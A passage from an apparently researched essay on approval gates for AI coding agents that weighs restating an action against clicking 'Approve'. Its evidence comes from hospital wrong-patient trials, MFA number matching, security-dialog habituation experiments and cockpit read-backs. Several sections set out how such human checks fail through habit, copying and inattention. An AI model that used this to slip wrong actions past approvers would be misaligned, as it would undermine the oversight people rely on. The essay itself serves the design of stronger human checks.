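Chen and colleagues proposed software that transcribes both sides of a radio exchange, pairs each instruction with its read-back and alerts the controller if the two disagree or the read-back is missing. Deciding what counts as disagreement was a central difficulty. They analyzed 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at New York's John F. Kennedy airport and found that read-backs often reordered the parts of an instruction. In one exchange, the controller told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway. The pilot's read-back left out the turn, and the controller did not correct the omission, perhaps because the route made the direction obvious.

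*SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to check read-backs, and gives two examples in which the model was right and another component of the system was wrong. In the first, the controller assigned heading 330 and the pilot read back 30. The other component labeled the read-back correct, but the language model detected the error. In the second, the pilot used slightly different words but kept all the essential information. The other component labeled this read-back incorrect, while the language model correctly accepted it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either component is right.

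A gate that requires an exact database name avoids most of this difficulty. One that accepts "the old orders database", typed or spoken, needs software to work out which database the user means. A language model could do this, but it might misjudge what the user's words cover, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode might. A gate could reduce that risk by searching for databases that match the phrase and asking the user to choose if it finds more than one.

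### Number matching in login approvals

The closest thing to official guidance on restatement comes from login security. Many organizations require a second step after the password, often a notification on the user's phone with an "Approve" button. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger hundreds of these notifications, hoping that the user will approve one by accident or to make them stop. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends a defense for organizations that can't yet adopt stronger login methods. The login screen displays a number, and the user has to enter it on the phone to approve the login.

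When an attacker logs in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user doesn't have it and can't approve the request even if they want to. CISA adds that this gives attackers less reason to send many requests. But CISA considers number matching weaker than login methods designed to resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks the user into handing over information.

NIST used to allow a method in which the user compares codes on two screens and presses a button to approve. Under its current guidelines, this is "no longer considered acceptable" because it makes people more likely to approve without comparing the codes. The user must now transfer the code from one device to the other, by hand or with help from something like a barcode. NIST's *Change Log* lists the ban on comparison among the changes in the new revision.

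Picking the code from a list doesn't satisfy the rule either, because a short list makes guessing too easy. Gates that ask the user to select a target have the same problem. If a gate hides the agent's choice among three databases, a user who picks one at random has a one in three chance of choosing "orders-active" and allowing the deletion. With ten databases, the chance falls to one in ten, but the list takes longer to read.

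NIST's reasoning supports requiring people to do something that they can't do without looking, but it doesn't show that number matching would catch an agent's errors. The number is arbitrary and unrelated to the action, so entering it is not a restatement in the sense used here. Entering it shows only that the approver can see the screen where the request began. In the running example, the user started the agent's task and can see its screen, so they could copy "47" correctly from the laptop to the phone and still approve deleting the live database.

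Number matching would be more useful if somebody else had started the agent session, because the approver would have no number to enter. To catch a wrong target, the second screen would have to show information about the target from a source other than the agent, such as the supplier's invoice or a colleague's ticket requesting the deletion.

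## Do restatements catch more errors than clicks?

No published experiment appears to have tested a restatement requirement on people who approve an agent's actions. Participants in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan did not have to restate any action.

The closest evidence comes from hospitals. Three teams tried to stop clinicians from ordering drugs, scans and tests for the wrong patient. One of them directly compared clicking with retyping and found that retyping prevented more errors. But the clinicians were checking their own orders, not a machine's proposals, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents.

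### Clicking and retyping in a hospital trial

To order a drug by computer, a clinician opens a patient's record and then an order screen. If the wrong record is open, the order goes to the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested two ways of preventing this at Montefiore, a hospital system in New York. They randomly divided 4,028 clinicians into three groups:

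- **No check.** The order screen opened as usual.
- **One click.** An alert showed the patient's name, gender and age, and the clinician clicked once to continue.
- **Re-entry.** The order screen stayed locked until the clinician entered the patient's initials, gender and age. For a 58-year-old woman named Maria Lopez, that would be "ML", female and 58.

The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and covered 901,776 ordering sessions, about 224 per clinician. The trial's public registration, Montefiore's *Investigating Wrong-Patient Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Errors*, lists no exclusions among clinicians who placed orders, so the result doesn't depend on unusually careful volunteers.

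Compared with no check, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a summary of the group's research, gives 41% for re-entry, presumably because of rounding. Because these errors are so rare, the percentage reduction in the odds is practically the same as the percentage reduction in the number of errors.

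For every 100 wrong-patient orders without a check, we would expect about 84 with a click and 60 with retyping. Retyping therefore prevented two and a half times as many errors as clicking. Clinicians who retyped made about 29% fewer errors than those who clicked. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The trial measured only the end result, so it can't separate the errors that clinicians noticed while reading the patient's details from those that the software blocked because the details didn't match. It also doesn't show that typing itself made the difference, because re-entry takes longer than a click and the extra time may have helped. A later hospital report gives the re-entry time in this trial as 6.6 seconds.

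A US federal safety guide cites the trial in recommending that clinicians enter a patient's initials before signing an order, according to Columbia University.

### Counting errors by their corrections

Hospitals rarely learn about wrong-patient orders from staff reports. Columbia University says that voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital. Adelman and colleagues instead searched the ordering system's records for a pattern they called retract-and-reorder, in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten minutes.

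To check the measure, the researchers phoned clinicians soon after such events. They confirmed 170 of 223 events, or 76%, as wrong-patient orders. The others included coincidences, such as a clinician who canceled a duplicate order and then ordered the same thing for another patient. From this measure, the researchers estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders. Lambert (2022), in *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems*, reports that the researchers rated 166 of these errors life-threatening and 359 serious.

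The false alarms probably make the checks look less effective than they were. Of 100 events in the group without a check, about 76 would be real errors and 24 coincidences. If re-entry had no effect on coincidences, the 60 events that remained would include the same 24, so real errors would have fallen from 76 to 36, or by a little over half. The same calculation raises the effect of the click from 16% to about 21%.

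A more serious weakness is that the measure counts only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves. When nobody notices that an order went to the wrong patient, nobody cancels it, and the records contain nothing unusual. In symbols, with W for the number of wrong-patient orders and c for the share that clinicians correct in time, the measure counts:

W × c

A check can lower this product without making patients safer. Suppose clinicians place 100 wrong-patient orders and would correct 80 of them within minutes. If retyping prevents 32 of those 80 but none of the 20 that nobody would have noticed, the count falls by 40%, from 80 to 48, while the number of uncorrected errors stays at 20. The check could also lower c. Clinicians who have just typed a patient's initials may feel sure that they have the right record and stop looking for errors. They would then correct fewer errors,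 and the count would fall even if they made just as many.

In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the measure misses errors that reach patients and cause harm. They defend it by arguing that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and occur up to 100 times as often, which gives researchers enough events for a large trial. Their argument about frequency is convincing, but they assume that the causes are the same. The errors that people correct within minutes may just be the easiest to notice.

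Interviews with the clinicians give the assumption some support. Spector and colleagues report that interruptions explained 80.6% of the wrong-patient orders. Clicking the name next to the right one in a list explained only 10.6%, though researchers had suspected when the trial began that it caused many of them. An interruption could plausibly cause both errors that a clinician soon notices and errors that nobody notices.

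The interviews also help explain why re-entry worked. A doctor who returns to the wrong record after a phone call usually still knows which patient they meant to treat. The error is a slip, and the doctor already has the information needed to catch it.

### A forced pause without typing

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a dialog that required no typing. In five emergency departments, it appeared at the start of each ordering session and prompted the clinician to confirm the patient's identity. The clinician couldn't dismiss it for 2.5 seconds.

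Wrong-patient orders, again measured by retract-and-reorder, immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the change. Green and colleagues did not randomize clinicians, but the initial fall persisted when they compared the emergency departments with hospital wards. A general improvement across the hospitals is therefore an unlikely explanation.

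Clinicians kept the dialog open for 4.2 seconds on average, so most took longer than the required delay. Those who then said they had the wrong patient averaged 4.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 for the others. The difference is small, but we would expect it if people needed slightly longer to recognize an error.

The check took about 1.5 hours of physician time for each retract-and-reorder event it prevented, or nearly 1,300 dialogs at 4.2 seconds each. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the check took an average of 2.1 minutes per shift, which would be about 30 dialogs. At those rates, it would prevent one such event every 43 shifts.

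The time spent per prevented error may be less than 1.5 hours. According to a later hospital report, clinicians in this study abandoned about one ordering session in 200 because they had selected the wrong patient. At that rate, they would have abandoned about six sessions over 1,300 dialogs, but the retract-and-reorder measure registered only one prevented error. Some of those clinicians would have noticed the wrong name before signing an order anyway. Others might never have noticed it, and the measure would miss those prevented errors because it only counts errors that clinicians later correct.

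Whether the time was well spent also depends on how serious the errors were. According to The Hospitalist, only 21% of the retracted orders were for medications, 41% were for diagnostic procedures, and the rest were nursing and miscellaneous orders. It is easier to justify spending 1.5 hours to stop a dangerous drug than an unnecessary blood test.

Green's results weaken the case that typing explains the whole reduction in errors from re-entry at Montefiore. A click reduced errors by 16%, a click after a forced delay by 30%, and re-entry by 40%. If these figures were directly comparable, the delay alone would account for 14 of the 24 percentage points between clicking and retyping. But they come from different hospitals and different kinds of study, and the emergency departments started with more than three times the error rate that Adelman and colleagues had estimated for their four hospitals.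 A fair test would give clinicians either a typing task or a forced delay of the same length, which none of the three hospital studies did.

### Eight weeks at St. Barnabas

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes how St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx tried re-entry in everyday practice. Emergency clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth at the start of each ordering session. If the details didn't match the open record, a second screen let the clinician correct a typing error. After another mismatch, the system blocked the clinician from continuing.

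Wrong-patient orders fell 35%, from an average of 6.125 a week to 4 a week over eight weeks. The hospital had no control group, and the numbers are small. There were 32 errors over the eight weeks, compared with 49 at the earlier rate. If the earlier average also covers eight weeks, chance alone could produce much of the difference, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 60% to no change.

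The 49% decrease in the report's abstract refers to the emergency department's share of all such errors in the health system, which fell from 37% to 19%. That share can shrink because errors increase elsewhere, and the published figures suggest that errors outside the department rose from about 11 a week to about 17. Either the emergency department improved while other departments got worse, or the number of errors varies considerably between periods. Both possibilities are reasons to use a control group.

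The check initially added 6.2 seconds to each session, but only 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew it well. Green's clinicians spent slightly longer, 4.2 seconds, on a dialog with nothing to type, so a short restatement need not take longer than a forced pause.

The design also made copying easy. The dialog covered about three-quarters of the screen, and *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* notes that the patient's initials and birth year were still visible behind it. A clinician with the wrong record open could copy those details, pass the check and place the order for the wrong patient. Hiding the details would have required clinicians to restate them from memory.

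Some clinicians told the project team that, before they typed anything, the prompt made them realize they had the wrong patient. They then canceled the session and chose the right patient. These comments are anecdotal, but they suggest that part of the benefit came from interrupting people and asking about identity. A forced pause might have worked equally well for those clinicians.

During testing, the prompt sometimes failed to appear, and entering the wrong details could block a clinician from ordering anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. The team fixed both faults. Designers of approval gates that block mismatches should also plan how a legitimate user can start again.

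| Study | Check | Fall in wrong-patient orders | Time per check | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelman and colleagues | One click | 16% | – | Randomized group with no check |
| Adelman and colleagues | Initials, gender and age | 40% | 6.6 seconds | Randomized group with no check |
| Green and colleagues | Confirmation after a 2.5-second delay | 30%, then 25% after two years | 4.2 seconds | Earlier rate, with hospital wards as a further comparison |
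| St. Barnabas Hospital | Initials and year of birth | 35% | 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 with practice | Earlier rate only |

### Stating the reason for an order

A clinician can also restate why they are placing an order. Lambert tested alerts that appeared when a clinician prescribed certain drugs to a patient whose record listed no matching condition. The clinician had to address the missing diagnosis, typically by selecting one from a list. A clinician about to prescribe a diabetes drug in the wrong patient's record may notice the error when asked to state that this patient has diabetes.

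The number of wrong-patient orders that clinicians signed and then corrected did not change significantly. But clinicians more often started an order, abandoned it before signing, and placed it for another patient. These events rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. A similar count for wrong drugs rose from 280 to 373.

The increase suggests that the alerts helped clinicians catch errors earlier. Annoyance might make a clinician give up on an order, but it wouldn't explain why they then placed it for another patient. Yet if clinicians were catching more errors before signing, we would expect fewer to remain afterwards, and Lambert found no clear fall in wrong-patient orders. The study's results are also much less secure than those of the randomized trial, because it compared periods before and after the alerts began, and those periods included the COVID-19 pandemic, which severely disrupted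 the New York hospitals.

Lambert's findings also show that results depend heavily on when researchers count errors. Counting only retract-and-reorder events would have made the alerts look useless against wrong-patient errors, while counting only abandoned orders would have made them look very effective.

### Photographs and clearer names

Hospitals have also reduced wrong-patient orders without asking clinicians to do anything extra. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined about 2.56 million orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of an error in a children's hospital system,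 after adjusting for differences between patients, clinicians and circumstances.

That matches the effect of re-entry in the trial by Adelman and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker because neither study assigned photographs at random. Staff may find it easier to photograph a stable patient than one who arrives in an emergency, and clinicians may make fewer errors with stable patients. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem but may not remove it.

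More distinctive names helped too. Newborns often receive temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson", which are easy to confuse. Columbia University describes a 50-bed intensive care unit that added the mother's first name, so the babies became "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, although this was also a before-and-after study.

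"Orders-active" and "orders-archive" are easy to confuse, like the babies' names. If a company renamed the databases "live-customer-orders" and "old-orders-2019", an approver would be more likely to notice the wrong one, whether they clicked or typed. Restatement should therefore be compared with a clearer prompt as well as with the ordinary "Approve" button. No hospital study compared re-entry with photographs or clearer names in a randomized trial, so we don't know which works best or how much they would achieve together.

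### Saying the action aloud

The figures for spoken checks look stronger than those for typing, but the evidence behind them is weaker. Supporters of pointing and calling often cite a 1994 laboratory experiment credited to Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. People doing a simple task reportedly made 2.38 errors per 100 actions with no special step, 1.5 when they only pointed, 1.0 when they only spoke, and 0.38 when they did both.

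Speaking alone reduced errors by 58%, and speaking and gesturing together reduced them by 84%. But people usually quote these figures without the number of participants or trials, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference is due to chance. The participants were also doing a simple laboratory task, and their error rate was more than ten times that of the emergency departments in Green's study. The experiment suggests that speech and gesture can help people concentrate on their own task, but we can't infer from it whether they would help people catch another party's errors.

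*Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* tested speaking aloud alongside other measures in a simulated chemotherapy clinic. Nurses made more errors when interrupted while programming drug pumps. The combined measures, which also included no-interruption zones and motion-activated indicators, significantly reduced those errors. The experiment can't show how much speaking aloud contributed, and the other measures may have worked by preventing interruptions.

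Read-back is common when laboratories telephone urgent results. *Critical insights*, a study of how quickly one laboratory reported such results, cites a survey of 121 institutions in which 96% of these calls included a read-back. Busy staff will evidently repeat a message when the practice is well established. The 96% figure does not measure how many errors the callers caught.

### Checking a machine's proposal

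A clinician who discovers the wrong name on an order has usually found their own mistake, which they have no reason to defend and can correct at once. An approver who sees "orders-active" has to decide whether the agent made an error or acted on information the approver doesn't have. Someone may have renamed the database, or the agent may have found that the old one was already gone. That doubt may make restatement less effective with agents than it was in hospitals, especially if the approver copies the agent's answer.

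Clinicians also generally know whom they intend to treat, whereas an approver may have given the agent only a general goal.

In other respects, the hospital evidence is more relevant to agents than the experiments on approval prompts. Only about 2 of every 1,000 orders in Green's emergency departments were for the wrong patient, so clinicians had little reason to expect an error. In the prompt experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, between a third and a half of the requests were bad. The hospital checks also reduced errors over months or years of real work with real consequences.

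Research on "cognitive forcing" is closer to the problem of judging a machine's proposal. A cognitive forcing step makes people think before they accept a computer's recommendation, for example by requiring them to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation. A recalled restatement likewise requires thought before approval. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which proposes defenses against manipulative chatbots, reviews this research and finds mixed results. In one-off decisions, forcing steps reduced uncritical acceptance of the computer's advice more reliably than explanations did. But three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, most clearly among those who take little pleasure in thinking hard.

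Estimating violence risk requires judgment, and someone who commits to a poor estimate may have no better basis for rejecting the computer's. But a user who wants "orders-archive" deleted has a definite answer that software can compare with the agent's. Recall should therefore work better for the database than it did for the psychiatric cases, though this is only a prediction.

Plausible safety measures can fail when researchers test them. US guidance once recommended, based on expert opinion, that clinicians keep only one patient's record open at a time. According to Spector and colleagues, a randomized trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders found that this limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders compared with allowing up to four open records.

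A trial of restatement for agents would be easier to run than the hospital trials, because researchers could plant the errors and count every one that approvers missed. They could swap in a wrong target once per session, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and randomly assign each person to one of four prompts: a click, a click after a delay, a copied restatement or a recalled one. Matching the delay to the typing time would show whether typing adds anything beyond a pause. They would also need to record how long each prompt took and how often it blocked a correct action.

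The number of participants a trial would need depends on the size of the effect. In Anthropic's experiment, people who clicked stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If copying raised that rate to 20%, a trial would need about 530 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. If recall raised it to 50%, about 25 per group would be enough.

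## Does restating become as automatic as clicking?

A coding agent can produce dozens of approval prompts in one task, so a restatement requirement has to keep working after people get used to it. Clicking gets less reliable with repetition. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Typing could become less reliable too if approvers learn to copy a name while thinking about something else. In experiments with security dialogs, people who had to retype text stayed alert much longer than people who clicked. But those experiments took minutes, and the ones on repetition tested whether people noticed a new message, not whether they could tell a wrong target from a right one.

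### Raskin's argument against confirmations

Jef Raskin, who created Apple's Macintosh project, made a well-known case against confirmation dialogs in *The Humane Interface* (2000). According to Salon (2000), he based the book on decades of research into how people's brains cope with engineered systems, from aircraft to computers.

As MeatballWiki summarizes his argument, people who do something often stop having to think about it, which frees them to concentrate on other tasks. People also answer confirmation dialogs often, so confirming becomes a habit too. Someone who deletes files every day and always answers "Yes" will eventually treat deleting and confirming as one action. When they delete the wrong file, they will confirm it before they have time to reconsider.

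*Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, an article in *A List Apart* by Raskin's son Aza, uses the example of closing a program. Users who always see "Are you sure you want to quit?" learn to close and click in a single movement. The Raskins preferred a good undo command, which helps users after they notice the error. Van Rossum (2005), who created the programming language Python, restated the argument in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* but thought Jef Raskin took it too far. He wrote that there were several arguments on the other side.

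The argument that typing a confirmation becomes automatic is strongest when the answer never varies, as with a gate that makes the user type "DELETE". With a restatement requirement, the answer changes with the target. Someone who approves the deletion of a different database each time can't memorize what to type, but they can still make a routine of finding the name, copying it and pressing Enter.

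Some targets also recur. Suppose a developer's agent restarts "web-server-1" twenty times a day, and the developer has learned to type that name without thinking. If the agent tries to restart "web-server-7" by mistake, the habitual name won't match and the gate will stop the restart. The habit is dangerous when the developer wants to restart "web-server-7" but the agent picks "web-server-1". The developer types the usual name, it matches, and the wrong server restarts. Hiding the agent's target wouldn't prevent this, because the developer never looks at it.

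### Retyping a publisher's name

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested a dialog that required a copied restatement. Before installing a program, the user had to retype its publisher's name, which the dialog displayed. The dialog blocked pasting but accepted any capitalization. The text box appeared only when the user moved the mouse to the install option, so people who declined didn't have to type anything.

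In the first of three experiments, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and offered them a dollar to review three online games, without telling them that the study was about security. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which displayed what looked like a Windows dialog for installing Silverlight, a Microsoft plugin that the site supposedly needed. Some participants saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher, while others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and zeros in place of both o's.

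Of the 4,048 people who began, 1,771 never reached the dialog, which left 2,277 divided among 24 groups. Retyping can't have driven those people away, because they left before seeing it. Each remaining participant saw one version of the dialog, once. The groups with a plain dialog and with retyping produced these results:

| | Plain dialog | Retyping |
|---|---|---|
| Installed from "Microsoft" | 64 of 101 (63%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |
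| Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | 53 of 87 (61%) | 31 of 96 (32%) |
| Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and could not identify the publisher afterwards | 44 of 87 (51%) | 8 of 96 (8%) |

People who saw the plain dialog installed the fake plugin almost as often as the real one, so the publisher's name barely affected their decision. Retyping roughly halved installations of the fake without noticeably reducing installations of the real one. Such a selective effect would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.018).

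Another version highlighted the publisher's name and kept the install option inactive for five seconds. In that group, 60% installed the real plugin and 31% installed the fake, almost the same as with retyping, so typing may not have been the reason for the earlier result. As in the hospital studies, a pause seems to achieve much of what retyping does, at least the first time people see it.

### Copying a near copy

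The 31 people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the plugin anyway are the people in this experiment who most closely resemble an approver who copies "orders-active" while meaning "orders-archive". Eight of them could not identify the publisher when the researchers asked soon afterwards. They had either not noticed the odd spelling or already forgotten it. They were seeing the dialog for the first time, so people can restate by rote without weeks of practice.

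The other 23 picked the misspelled name from a list of possible answers. Some may have noticed the spelling and decided that it didn't matter. In pilot tests, people who recognized the error but still installed the software often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Others may have understood the problem only when they saw both "Microsoft" and "Miicr0s0ft" in the list. Most of the people who made the error had read the name well enough to recognize it later, so forcing them to read it more carefully probably wouldn't have helped much.

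"Orders-active" would be harder to catch than "Miicr0s0ft". Anyone who can spell Microsoft can see that the fake is wrong, but "orders-active" is the correctly spelled name of a real database and is wrong only because the user meant a different one. On the other hand, a user who asked for a specific database has a more definite expectation than a game reviewer who has just learned they need a plugin.

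### When typing discourages everyone

The second experiment used the same cover story but replaced the installation dialog with a request for permission. The game asked to store either a harmless website cookie or to gain access to all the files and folders on the computer. Of the 638 people whom the researchers recruited, 573 reached the dialog. The retyping groups were much smaller this time, with about 30 people in each:

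| | Plain dialog | Retyping |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed the cookie | 47 of 82 (57%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Allowed access to all files | 41 of 81 (51%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

Retyping cut dangerous approvals to 7%, but it also cut approval of the harmless request (first row) by more than half. The proportional drop was larger for dangerous approvals, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

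The researchers again tested whether people knew what the dialog had requested. Of the 28 people who had to retype a phrase to approve the dangerous request, 15 couldn't identify the request, and all 15 had refused it. Many probably refused because they didn't want to type a phrase just for a game they could skip.

Of the 81 people who saw the plain dialog, 34 approved the dangerous request and failed to identify it afterwards. Nobody in the retyping group did, a statistically significant difference. Retyping therefore seems to prevent uninformed approvals, but partly by preventing approvals of any kind. Users who asked an agent to do a task can't skip it so easily, so a lower approval rate is poor evidence that they are reading more carefully.

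### After two and a half minutes

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to get participants thoroughly used to a dialog by paying them 50 cents to answer as many copies of it as possible in five minutes. Each copy had a status line with a useless message, such as how many questions the participant had dismissed so far, and the only available answer was "Yes". After 150 seconds, the message changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish the study early. The researchers counted the people who pressed "No" the first time they saw this instruction.

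Of the 95 people who had to retype the status line before pressing "Yes", 74% responded to the new message at once, compared with 14% of the 99 people who had a plain dialog. All but six of the 878 people recruited finished the study.

The groups had very different amounts of practice because typing is slow. Before the change, the median participant completed 54 dialogs in the plain group but only six in the retyping group, which gave people little chance to start retyping without thinking. The researchers partly addressed this by giving another group only 22 plain dialogs, and that group did no better, at 13%. The comparison was still unfair, because that group also had more practice than the retyping group.

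Practice made retyping faster. People took a median of 58 seconds on the first dialog, 18 on the second and about 16 on the last one before the change. A typical message had around 45 characters, which would take about 14 seconds to type at 40 words a minute, so by the end people had little time left for anything except typing. With the plain dialog, the time fell from 10 seconds to one.

### The 2014 follow-up

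A fair test must show people both dialogs equally often and include a group that has hardly seen them, so that researchers can measure the decline. *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), the follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added both. Bravo-Lillo's doctoral thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), reports the results in detail. The task was nearly the same, but it lasted up to ten minutes and paid a dollar. The new message appeared after one, three or 20 dialogs, or after a fixed period of repetition.

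The table gives the share of people who responded to the new message immediately. With the "swipe" design, users had to move the mouse across the status line before they could press "Yes". The "highlight and delay" design drew users' attention to the line and made them wait.

| Dialogs before the change | Plain | Highlight and delay | Swipe | Retyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 83% | 58% | 71% |
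| 3 | 40% | 80% | 54% | 76% |
| 20 | 21% | 60% | 55% | 87% |
| Fixed period | 7% | 44% | 59% | 87% |

After 20 dialogs, people who retyped were four times as likely to respond as people who clicked, so the advantage of retyping held, and even grew, with repetition. This comparison is fairer than the one under the heaviest repetition, where retypers had completed a median of 24 dialogs and clickers 192. Each figure comes from about 100 people.

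The results also help separate the effect of typing from that of waiting. After a single dialog, highlighting with a delay worked better than retyping, but after 20 it worked much worse. People can learn to think about something else while they wait, which is harder while typing a line that changes every time. The swipe took under four seconds with practice, compared with about 13 for retyping, and its effectiveness also didn't decline. But it never worked as well as retyping, and 45% of people still missed the message after 20 swipes.

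The rise from 71% to 87% is suspicious, because practice shouldn't make people more attentive. Bravo-Lillo suggests that retypers grew keener to escape a tedious task, so they were quicker to act on an offer to finish early. The same motive could have inflated their advantage over people who clicked. An approver who is annoyed by typing has no such reason to look for a problem, because completing the prompt is the fastest way to get rid of it.

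The instruction also made the correct response obvious. Anyone who retyped the changed message and then pressed "Yes" would have just typed an instruction to press "No". The prompt "orders-active" contains no such instruction. The experiment shows that people who retype a line keep reading it, but not that they keep checking whether it is right.

Dropout is a smaller concern. Of the 3,071 people recruited, 504 did not finish, and people who hated typing may have left. If the researchers divided everyone equally among the 24 groups, each group started with about 128 people, and the one that retyped 20 times ended with 99. Even if everyone who left that group would have ignored the new message, 67% of the starting group would have responded, more than three times the 21% with the plain dialog.

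The thesis says that the longest condition lasted 150 seconds, but 24 retypings at 13 seconds each would take more than five minutes, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The groups with a fixed number of dialogs are better evidence because they avoid this uncertainty.

### From minutes to months

The dialog experiments can't show what happens to someone who uses an approval gate every working day for a year. Bravo-Lillo acknowledges that people normally see security dialogs one at a time over long periods, whereas his participants saw dozens in a row.

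In the hospital trial at Montefiore, clinicians who had to re-enter a patient's details made 40% fewer wrong-patient orders over an average of 224 ordering sessions each. If re-entry had prevented every error at first and none once it became rote, it would have had to work perfectly for about 90 sessions to produce that reduction. If it had worn off after 20, it could have reduced errors by only 9%. This rough calculation assumes that clinicians made errors at a steady rate, but it makes a rapid loss of effect very unlikely. Green's forced pause also kept most of its effect for two years.

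The pause lasted in the hospitals, but the effect of highlighting and delay faded within minutes in the experiment. One possible reason is that clinicians opened the dialog about 30 times in a shift, with other work in between, while the experiment's participants faced one dialog after another. Clinicians also had a reason to keep checking, because wrong-patient orders matter to them. Coding agents fall between these two cases, since a developer may see a burst of prompts during one task and then none for hours.

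### Rote calls on the railway and in the cockpit

Spoken checks have the same weakness. In Japanese discussions of workplace safety, *keigaika* (形骸化) refers to a practice that people keep performing after it has lost its substance. Pointing and calling seems prone to this, since a driver who passes the same green signal every morning can point and say "clear" without really looking at it. Nobody checks the call against the signal, so it would sound the same if the signal were red.

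There appears to be no published measurement of how often workers make the expected call after misreading a signal. *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks* (Shigemori, Sato and Masuda, 2012) evaluated software that lets conductors and train operators experience five ways in which pointing and calling prevents errors. Trainees were more convinced of its value afterwards, and some railway companies now use the software. But the evaluation compared attitudes just before and just after training, which doesn't establish that people perform the checks attentively.

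Aviation provides a clearer example. In August 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed while taking off from Dallas/Fort Worth, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. During the pre-takeoff checklist, the flight engineer called out "flaps", and the first officer replied that they were at fifteen degrees with a green light, the correct response for a plane ready to leave. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had tried to take off without extending the flaps, the panels on the wings that provide extra lift at low speed.

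The recording doesn't show whether the first officer looked at the instruments. But pilots give the same answer before almost every takeoff, so he could have given it from habit. The plane also had an automatic warning that should have sounded when the crew tried to take off with the flaps in the wrong position, but it failed. A restatement is safer when a working automatic system checks it against the facts.

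A gate that compares values checks each answer automatically, but nothing checked the first officer's answer that way when he gave it. Pointing and calling also relies entirely on the worker's attention, so we expect habit to do more harm there than at such a gate.

### Changing the question

One way to keep people from answering by habit is to vary the detail they must restate. For example, an approver might have to give the database's name in one prompt, its server in the next, and the action in the third. They couldn't prepare the answer in advance, so they would have to read each question.

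There is no direct evidence on whether changing the text keeps restating from becoming automatic, over minutes or weeks. The follow-up experiment offers some indirect support, because the status line changed slightly each time and the people retyping it remained alert. But the researchers didn't compare changing text with text that stayed the same.

Changing the question also has a drawback, because the gate asks each question less often. If "orders-active" and "orders-archive" are on the same server and the agent is about to delete the wrong one, only the question about the name can expose the error. A gate that chooses among three questions at random will ask that one a third of the time. Suppose a gate that always asks for the name catches 30% of wrong names once people are used to it. To do equally well, the varied gate would have to catch 90% when it asks for the name.

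A better design would always ask for the detail most likely to be wrong and add a second question that varies, though this takes more time. The second question should also be about the action. An unpredictable but unrelated task, such as typing the third word of the prompt backwards, would draw the user's attention away from the database.

### Changing the look

Researchers have tested changes to a warning's appearance over longer periods than any other remedy. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) describes a study that recorded people's brain activity and eye movements and collected data in the field. Part of it followed people for a week. The more often they saw a security warning, the more they tuned it out, but slight changes to its appearance helped them pay attention and comply "20 percent more of the time". The university doesn't explain whether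 this means 20 percentage points or a fifth more.

A week is much more informative than five minutes, but the study was about warnings, and complying with a warning is simpler than checking a database's name. Changing the prompt's color may make someone look at it without helping them remember which database they wanted.

An eye-catching prompt can lose its effect with repetition, so its look has to keep changing. In the first experiment in *Your Attention Please*, yellow text on a black background reduced installations of the fake plugin to 39%, compared with 61% for the plain dialog. In the third experiment, after repetition, people with the same color scheme did about as badly as people with the plain dialog. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which a new design made people more alert, but their inattention returned when the old design did. Users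 of a gate that rotates among three designs could therefore end up ignoring all three.

### Asking less often

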